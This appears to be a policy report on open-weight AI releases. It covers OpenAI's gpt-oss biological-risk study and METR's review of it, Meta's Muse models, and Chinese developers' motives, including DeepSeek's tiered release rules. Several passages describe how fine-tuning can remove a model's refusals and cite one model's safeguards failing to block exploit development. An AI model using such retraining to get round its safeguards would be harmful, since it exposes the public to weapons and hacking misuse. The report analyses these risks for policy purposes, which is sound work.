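Timing also helped OpenAI. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with R1, then added Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking after they came out partway through the process. These newer models were good enough to support the conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had kept to its July date, it would have had weaker rivals for comparison, and the same model would have looked like a bigger step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of relative thresholds and write that developers must also consider absolute risk.

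### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to criticise its method. They saw an early draft of the study, with trial results from o4-mini, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench.

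These changes made the test harder to pass, at least by accident. But the reviewers had a narrow task. METR (2025) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could only suggest improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights, and METR gave no view. The review also left out attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result for anyone to use.

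METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for rating a model High. When METR asked what scores would meet it, OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after publication, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the numbers, the reasoning or how it had registered them. OpenAI also had METR remove from its review a reference to how the published study differed from the draft on this subject, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

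### Could a result have stopped the release?

Almost no other open model has been tested as well as gpt-oss for what it could do after outsiders modify it. The researchers used OpenAI's training methods, which few attackers have, but they list ways they may still have fallen short, including small datasets, simple tools and no further training on raw biology texts. Outsiders can check much of the work, because the study and the model card describe the tests and anyone with enough computing power can try to increase the model's capabilities further.

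It is harder to judge whether OpenAI fixed its criterion beforehand. It had defined High in words before it tested gpt-oss, but a verbal definition leaves room to choose the threshold. On the multiple-choice questions, every model beat the 63% baseline for a strong individual expert, and none reached the 80% that experts score when their most common answer is used. A company that could choose between those baselines after seeing the scores could present the same results as alarming or reassuring. If OpenAI did register its thresholds in advance, it could show this by publishing them with their dates.

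ProtocolQA shows how much can depend on one test. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on all but ProtocolQA of four biology tests. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided a unique signal, which is a fair reason, but without it o3 would have passed all the remaining tests in that group. o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which did not exist before this study.

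OpenAI assessed gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so any safety margin must have been small. OpenAI has not said how far below High a model must be before it will publish the weights.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a worse result would have stopped the release, but there is some reason to think it would have. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and launched it anyway, as a hosted service with extra safeguards. OpenAI could not do the same with published weights, so a High rating for gpt-oss would have been very awkward. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of High. The July delay also caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but a delay to run tests does not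 show what the company would have done if the tests had gone badly.

The comparison with other open models seems to have been a secondary consideration. OpenAI's main finding, that gpt-oss stayed below High, did not depend on other models, and OpenAI presented the comparison as an additional question. But Wallace and colleagues write that they gave such comparisons more weight than in previous OpenAI releases. The comparison also allowed them to call a small increase in biological capability acceptable, though they do not say how large an increase would have been too large.

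The finding applies to August 2025 and soon became outdated. Zhang notes that by that December, DeepSeek had published a model that outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the closed GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, o3 could not break into an easy simulated network. A developer that repeated the gpt-oss comparison today would measure against a much higher baseline.

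### The business explanation

OpenAI also had good business reasons to publish. Altman told CNBC that without an American alternative the world would build mostly on Chinese open models. "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large," he said of this reason, as NDTV reports. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, likewise presents the release as a response to the many Chinese models that followed DeepSeek's. Altman also gave reasons of principle, citing democratic values and the aim of getting AI to as many people as possible. Both these principles and the wish to keep developers away from Chinese competitors favored releasing the models.

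OpenAI gave up little by publishing gpt-oss. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who observed that the company had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components, so the release revealed none of the designs behind its best models. gpt-oss was about as good as o4-mini, and customers who wanted something better, or a model that handles images, still had to pay for the API. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the open models "complementary" to the company's other products.

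At the launch of gpt-oss, Goldman reports, OpenAI declined to compare its performance with that of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models and left that to others. In the safety study OpenAI did compare them, and the strength of the Chinese models helped the case for release. There may be innocent reasons for the difference, since safety tests and performance comparisons measure different things. Still, a company that wants to publish its model benefits from citing strong rivals when it argues about danger and leaving them out when it advertises.

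The two explanations are compatible. Competition can explain why OpenAI wanted to publish a model, and the safety tests can explain why it allowed itself to publish this one. Separating the two explanations requires cases where commercial interests and test results favored different decisions. The clearest would be a model that OpenAI had good commercial reasons to publish but held back because of a test result. The minutes of the Safety Advisory Group would also help if they showed that the group could have stopped the launch and had named a result that would make it do so.

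Safety tests may have determined whether OpenAI could release gpt-oss, but they don't explain which models it considers releasing in the first place. When gpt-oss came out in August 2025, OpenAI said it was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, so it had still not published the weights of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. GPT-3 is far weaker than gpt-oss, and by the reasoning OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, releasing GPT-3 would have added almost no risk. Something other than danger must have kept it closed, perhaps trade secrets, legal worries about the training data or a lack of interest.

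In October 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models adapted from gpt-oss to check content against a written policy. It has not released the weights of its more recent flagships. The releases listed on its website for 9 July to 4 November 2026, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Terra, include no open-weight model, although the company signed the industry letter in favour of open weights that July. Astra is rated Critical, and that danger is reason enough to withhold its weights. OpenAI could run the gpt-oss tests on the smaller and cheaper models on the list and publish the results, which would show whether risk or revenue is the obstacle to releasing their weights.

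## Why did Meta open its models, close them and open them again?

Meta changed its policy on weights twice in 2026, which makes its motives easier to study than OpenAI's. The company, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the weights of its Llama models until 2025. It launched Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026 and began publishing weights again that August.

The timing of Meta's decisions should differ depending on whether principle, competition or evidence of risk mattered most. If Meta's principles changed, its leaders should have started arguing for the new ones at about the same time as each decision, and applied them to strong and weak models alike. If competition mattered most, Meta should have published weights while it had little to sell and closed its models once it had one that customers would pay for. If evidence of risk mattered most, Meta should have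 closed its models after a bad test result and reopened them after a better one, whatever its rivals were doing.

It is hard to tell whether competition or risk explains Meta's decisions, because a more capable model is usually both more valuable and more dangerous. Details that bear on only one of these explanations, such as the terms of a licence, can therefore be better evidence than the timing of the decisions.

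### Llama and the letter of July 2024

Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone soon leaked the weights. That July it let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. In April 2024 it published two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and in July it published a version with 405 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in an interview reposted by Futu News that the company was still training the largest version when it published the smaller two, which suggests that it was not deliberately staging the release.

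Zuckerberg published a letter defending open models that July. Fortune (2025) quotes its argument of principle, that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes its business argument, that publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta did not depend on selling access to models. Zuckerberg also recalled how Apple's rules had constrained Meta's apps, and did not want the company to depend on a rival's closed model in the same way.

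Meta had reasons of both principle and business to publish its models, and Zuckerberg openly gave both. Evidence of risk is the weakest explanation for Meta's decisions in this period, because the company did not publish its first thresholds for release until 19 months after Llama 2.

Both reasons were conditional. The business argument would weaken if Meta started to sell access to its models. Zuckerberg had also limited the principle, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not open a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and publishing it seemed irresponsible.

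### A risk framework, a weak model and a new laboratory

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, in which it promised to follow a set process when developing its most advanced models and to take specified measures when a model reached a given level of risk. Two months later it released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against the framework. Meta introduced public reports of this kind a year later, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It may have assessed Llama 4 internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework's risk thresholds influenced the release.

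Llama 4 was a disappointment. Users reported mixed quality and bugs, which Meta attributed to software problems during the launch. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would bring new risks and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He added that a free society should still aim to empower people as much as possible. Many readers took his caution as a retreat from the 2024 letter, though it went little further than what he had told Patel.

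The statement cannot have been based on test results for the new laboratory's first model, which did not come out until the following April. Zuckerberg may well have expected stronger models to be more dangerous. That expectation is a fair reason for caution, but it is a forecast rather than evidence about a particular model.

Competition fits the timing better. Meta was now spending billions to catch up with the leaders, and if it succeeded, it would have a model worth selling. The same spending also made it more likely that Meta would build a dangerous model. Llama 4's poor reception was, if anything, a reason to stay open, because a company that has fallen behind usually gives up little by publishing its models.

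### Muse Spark and the case for closing it

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which the new laboratory had built from scratch over nine months. The model powered the Meta AI assistant. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) calls its closed release a break with the Llama tradition. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model in a year, ahead in some health and multimodal tests but behind in coding.

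Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, attributed the closure to risk. He told Bloomberg that the old approach no longer suited Meta's most advanced models, and that the company had kept Muse Spark closed after early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones (summarised in Particle.news, *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*).

The published evidence supports him. Meta had revised its rules in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sorts models into three levels of risk. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe through one of the listed scenarios, such as enabling a small group with little skill to carry out complex biological work. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if it could contribute to such a scenario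 even while Meta is still developing it, or if it would uniquely enable one in a way Meta cannot prevent.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, the company could not rule out that Muse Spark would give this kind of help with chemical or biological weapons, so it rated the model high risk before safeguards. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept making them, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. With these measures in place, it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

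None of them would have protected published weights for long. Given the evidence Meta had in April, its own rules gave it good reason to keep the weights private. This is the best evidence in Meta's record that a test result affected a decision about weights.

The same report also contains results that weaken the case a little. Meta ran Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models through tests of the steps that tend to hold attackers back:

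| Test (higher means more capable) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Anyone could already download a model that did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological test and equally well on the operational one. If Meta had considered only marginal risk, it would have had a weak biological reason to keep the weights private and a somewhat stronger chemical one. But its framework counts a scenario if attackers could not carry it out with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so another company's dangerous model doesn't make it acceptable for Meta to publish one too.

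The risk of hacking gave Meta less reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights. The model solved 65.4% of a set of hacking puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate or lower.

The timing leaves some doubt about whether the criterion came first. Meta announced the revised framework on the day it launched Muse Spark. It had published risk thresholds since 2025, so it did not invent the idea of thresholds for this model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it wrote the revisions before or after it had the biological results.

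Competition also gave reason to expect the closure. Meta was already offering Muse Spark to a few outside developers through a private API. Pease's *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release* describes how, in July, Meta opened a paid preview of Muse Spark 1.1 to developers, at prices meant to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter had defended open weights partly on the ground that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

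Danger can explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights, but not why it took until August to publish a much smaller model from the same family. Zuckerberg offered another reason for that delay.

### The return to open weights in August

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop, and promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg wrote that the company would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. This explanation is practical and doesn't involve principle, rivals or danger. It is plausible, because a new laboratory that is rebuilding its models from scratch may not have staff to spare for preparing a public release.

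Zuckerberg set out the wider case in an essay of about 6,500 words. *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him as rejecting the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" is safe. He wanted to distribute superintelligence widely instead. He held much the same principles in 2024 and still held them in April, when Meta closed Muse Spark, so they can't explain why the company changed course in August.

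Meta's competitive position had changed between April and August. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 in July, and Chinese open-weight models were attracting growing attention. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told CNBC, as Sunil reports, that most American competitors were closed and that Meta could meet an "insatiable demand" for open weights from outside China. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg complained that American restrictions benefited foreign laboratories. He wanted Washington to rethink its rules on training data and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies that publish weights have an interest in such changes, particularly if their foreign competitors already train more freely.

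Commentators were sceptical of Meta's account. Ars Technica's *Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) presented the announcement as one more change of plan. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* found the vision hard to dislike but doubted that Meta was willing or able to deliver it. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a supporter of open-source AI who said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta. He was right that Meta gains from becoming the standard, but it is not the only one to benefit, since people who run a free model save money whoever designed it.

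Evidence of risk doesn't explain the August release well, because Meta promised the Muse Spark 1.2 weights two months before it announced that the open version had passed its tests. A public promise makes a bad result harder to act on, but it doesn't make the tests a formality. Meta had spoken of releasing the weights within weeks but took more than nine weeks, and the version it published had received further safety training. Meta didn't say in its announcement how much of the delay was due to that training.

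Zuckerberg also promised that an independent board would check such decisions. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, a model needed the approval of Wang, the chief AI officer, who also led the laboratory that built it. An independent board with a real veto would make it much more credible that a bad result could stop a release. Meta did not mention the board when it announced its next open model in October.

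### What Meta published in October

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October 2026 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It can run on a pair of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Several companies offered it as a hosted service from the first day.

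Meta writes that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". In the announcement, Meta does not name the thresholds or give scores, but it refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) notes both the openness and the restrictions in its title.

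The April framework gives an example of such thresholds. For hacking, Meta would first test a model on simple challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model solved fewer than 75% in every category, its risk was moderate or lower. A model that reached 75% in any category had to attempt realistic attacks, and would count as high risk if, for example, it broke into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm. These thresholds may not have applied in October, because the announcement cites a document with a new title, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

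For open weights, the April framework also required the kind of testing that OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Meta committed to considering attackers who could retrain the model, and to training it in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do. If Meta followed the framework in October, Muse Spark Open passed a demanding test, but the announcement mentions neither kind of training.

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, says the model received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without the filters of a hosted service. This is a sensible precaution against casual misuse, because most people who download a model never retrain it. It offers much less protection against a determined attacker, who can retrain the model, and the same post advertises free software for fine-tuning it.

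Meta therefore has something to explain. In April it could not rule out that Muse Spark was a high risk in chemistry and biology, and in October it published the weights of a later version. There are several possible reasons:

- Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, for instance by filtering its training data more strictly.
- Better tests may have ruled out a danger that Meta could not exclude in April.
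- Meta may have loosened the thresholds when it replaced the framework.
- It may have decided that the new refusals were enough to lower the rating.

If Meta reopened its models because it had filtered their training data or tested them better, this would be a good example of a decision based on evidence. If it reopened them because it had loosened its risk thresholds, that would suggest the opposite, unless Meta had learned something that justified the change. New refusals would not be a sufficient reason to release the models, since fine-tuning could remove them.

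According to the PyTorch post, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is what a developer has before the later training that turns it into a finished product. Constantin reports that when Meta launched version 1.3 on 2 September, Wang called it the company's biggest jump in performance yet. Meta therefore got considerably better performance from this base than Muse Spark Open shows, and a well-funded outsider might recover part of the difference. A safety margin for later improvements would have to cover at least this one, since Meta had already seen it.

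Outsiders can now test all of this themselves. Mixpeek, a software company that lists the model, describes the Hugging Face download as gated, meaning that users must agree to conditions or request access first. Researchers with enough computing power can then retrain the model and publish what they find. Since Meta can no longer withdraw the weights, the promised evaluation report would have been more useful before the release. In April Meta had said that when it opened a closed model, it would promptly update the model's safety report.

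### Who pays, and what stayed closed

Meta published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets companies of any size use and sell the model. It published Muse Spark Open under a separate Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. This wording implies that some companies must pay or negotiate, as they must with Kimi K3, but the announcement gives no revenue limit for companies that host the model.

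Meta attached commercial conditions to the licence for its valuable open model but not to the small one's. Commercial interest can explain this difference, but risk cannot, because charging large companies doesn't change criminals' access and so doesn't make a model safer.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) connects the release with the European exemption for open-source models. The exemption is unlikely to have been a major reason for the release, since either the licence's commercial terms or the model's capabilities could disqualify Muse Spark Open. Wang's other remarks in the article suggest a larger aim. He expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants its centre of gravity to stay in the United States. He even expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this.

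Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. It had launched Wonder, which it describes as a frontier model, shortly before Muse Spark Open. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

This policy is reasonable for safety reasons, because Meta has had the least time to study the dangers of its most capable model, and weaker open models still bring many of the benefits. Meta also never promised to open everything. Zuckerberg said in August that the company would release "some" open models, and he had warned a year earlier that it would be selective.

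The policy is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument about power, which applies most strongly to the best model. On a podcast that Kitson mentions, he suggested that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta now does the same with Wonder, so it either makes an exception for itself or accepts that something else can matter more than spreading power.

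Kitson does not explain what Wang meant by performance. If Wang meant that Meta should not give its best work to competitors, that is an ordinary business reason. As for security, Kitson reports that Meta has published no performance data for Wonder, so outsiders cannot judge how much more dangerous its weights would be than those of Muse Spark Open.

Meta's decision on Muse Spark 1.3 would be a better test of its motives. In September the company had not decided whether to publish the model's weights. If Meta did establish the most that an outsider could get out of the base model before it released Muse Spark Open, publishing version 1.3 should add little danger, because it comes from the same base. But Meta would be giving away a better model that it could otherwise sell. If it keeps 1.3 closed and reports no test result that distinguishes the two models, competition will be a likelier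 reason than safety.

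## Why do Chinese developers publish their weights?

Meta returned to open weights in a market that Chinese companies already led. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on these companies (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that 22 models from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena in December 2025. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

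Chinese developers work under the same government and face the same shortage of advanced chips, but they don't all publish the weights of their best models. Differences between the companies' policies, and changes in those policies, are therefore better evidence of their motives than their public statements.

### What DeepSeek's founder believes

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has made the clearest case for publishing weights on principle. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one and said DeepSeek would not become closed-source. He also had practical reasons. He thought that secrecy would delay competitors only briefly, that DeepSeek's advantage was its team, and that engineers take pride in work that others build on. In a guide for users, DeepSeek describes itself as "adhering to an open-source approach"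 to make technology more inclusive.

DeepSeek's licences suggest that money was not its only reason for publishing its weights. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the licence for V3, released in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later DeepSeek released the stronger R1 under the MIT License, which has no such limits. A company interested only in money would more likely have tightened its terms as its models improved, as Moonshot AI did.

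But the principle cost DeepSeek little at first. The company grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research, so it did not depend on fees from customers. Liang would find it harder to act on his belief if DeepSeek came to need those fees.

### Winning users who don't trust a Chinese service

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview that the success of R1 changed the leadership's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn some money from its API. Li added that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". Cheung and Wang (2026) quote the interview in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

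A foreign bank that runs Z.ai's weights on its own servers does not have to trust the company with its data. An American developer has less need to offer this reassurance, so the same release is worth more to a Chinese developer. Z.ai also reversed its policy after seeing a competitor succeed, which is good evidence that commercial interest mattered.

The strategy has brought users. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. How much money these users bring in is less clear, and the companies try to earn it in different ways. Alibaba hopes that customers such as Singapore's national AI programme, which built its main language model on Qwen, will bring traffic to its cloud from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and work with clients on other companies'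 machines. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and a March 2025 report counted at least 72 local governments using versions of its models. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether these strategies will be profitable in the long run.

### Scarce chips and low prices

A company that sells access to a model needs chips to run it, and American export controls have made the best ones hard for Chinese companies to get. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

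Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve those users on their own hardware. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3, which fits this explanation. A chip shortage cannot be the whole reason for publishing, because a developer could license its weights privately to a few hosts. Publishing them also brings the attention that start-ups need to attract investors and staff.

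Low prices in China reduce the revenue a developer gives up by publishing its weights. DeepSeek's cheap V2 model set off a price war in May 2024, in which ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices. Closed models also become harder to sell once several good models are free. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such reversals to pressure from successful open models.

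Price competition doesn't force every company to publish, though. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, fought the same price war with its Doubao models and has kept their weights closed.

### Kimi K3 and the models that stay closed

Moonshot showed with Kimi K3 that a Chinese company would publish a model close to the frontier. At its launch in July 2026, K3 ranked first on a leaderboard based on developers' blind tests of frontend coding (building the visible part of a website). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the full weights a day earlier than promised.

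K3 was further behind in hacking. Webster cites a US and UK government analysis that found the offensive cyber abilities of the leading Chinese models to be significantly below those of the best American ones. The analysts also found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". K3's limited ability was therefore the main protection against its use for hacking, since its refusals failed even before anyone had trained them away.

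Alibaba has alternated between publishing and withholding the weights of its most powerful models. It published the weights of most Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. With Qwen 3.8 it returned to publishing the weights of its largest models, while seeking a share of the revenue that other companies earn from hosting them. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and managers cared more about income from the API.

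Webster thinks business is the most likely reason for the Qwen 3.6 decision, because Alibaba has the infrastructure to serve customers itself and can sell them other cloud services. ByteDance also has plenty of infrastructure. The start-ups have much less, and they publish their best models, although Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3. Commercial position would explain this pattern better than principle would, unless companies with large data centres also happen to believe less in openness.

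### What the state gains

The Chinese government has encouraged open source in AI since its 2017 national plan. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". At the same event, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help developing countries use AI.

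Beijing has several reasons to like open weights:

- Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to a published model, which makes Nvidia's software less indispensable.
- Chinese ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can withdraw it.
- Foreign users may adopt Chinese standards along with the models. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, calls this "using technology to carry rules".

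Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the international reach of Chinese models, including nearly a billion downloads of Qwen, strengthens Beijing's bid to lead in writing AI rules.

These benefits explain why the government allows and praises open release, but they don't show that the government causes companies to publish. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, overstates the case when it says China has gone "all in" on open source, since ByteDance keeps its models closed and Alibaba has wavered. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mostly created favourable conditions, such as a large supply of trained engineers, rather than subsidising open-weight developers directly. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and the premier invited Liang to a symposium only after V3 had made the company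 well known.

### Signs of tiered rules

Officials and scholars have also worried about misuse. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a framework issued by China's leading AI standards body in September 2025 showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. At a round table convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, for example because they could help someone make biological weapons.

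Cheung and Wang concluded in August 2026 that Beijing was moving towards such a tiered system, though only scholars and state media had discussed it openly. Officials had begun private talks with companies. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones.

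The first formal proposal was less restrictive of open weights than those talks suggested. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. The list excluded technology that developers had already made public through open source or academic papers. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, explain that companies that want to open-source AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, granted almost as soon as they applied. A ministry spokesperson linked these easier procedures to tiered management (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

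A Chinese company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would fall under the export rules and might need a full licence. If it published the same weights for anyone to download, including that customer, it would get a licence automatically. This is odd as security policy but makes more sense as industrial policy, because the rules protect technology that Chinese companies keep private while leaving them free to publish it if they choose.

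The draft list would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. A strong general model can do both, so the ministry could stop its release if it applies the list broadly. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

### Will Beijing stop open releases?

Both sides of this argument can cite Xi's Shanghai speech. He encouraged openness, but he also called for "security and controllability" and for better precautions against losing control of AI. Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

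People who expect a crackdown can argue that the danger is growing quickly. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, criminals and hostile states could use it against China's own systems. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also damage the country's reputation, and Webster compares this with the recriminations over Covid-19. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might alarm leaders even more. The government has cracked down on a successful industry before, in the campaign against technology companies that began in late 2020.

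Webster nevertheless thinks that officials will intervene only when they see risks that outweigh the benefits and that they cannot reduce in other ways. He doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt them to act, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Officials could respond to biological risks by requiring developers to filter their training data. The best open Chinese models are also roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first and believe that they will have time to block a release.

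That last argument is risky to rely on. Six months help only if a danger appears in an American model, and becomes known, before a Chinese developer publishes a comparable one. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reassurance, that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. But seven companies were renting out Kimi K3 on the day its weights appeared, so an attacker could use the model without owning the hardware to run it.

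A complete ban therefore looks less likely than limits on only the strongest models. Companies may also set such limits themselves, as DeepSeek did in December.

### DeepSeek's rules for release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, a year after it released V3.2 without documenting any safety evaluation. The policy begins from a commitment to openness. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that DeepSeek's stated aim is to manage the risks of open weights while preserving their value, rather than to treat openness itself as a risk.

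The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. In each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that customers can reach through an API. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

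- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model has passed the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get the approval of its ethics committee.
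- **L3:** The model reaches the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which it must document internally.

程 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that at L2 DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that keep working after release. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead.

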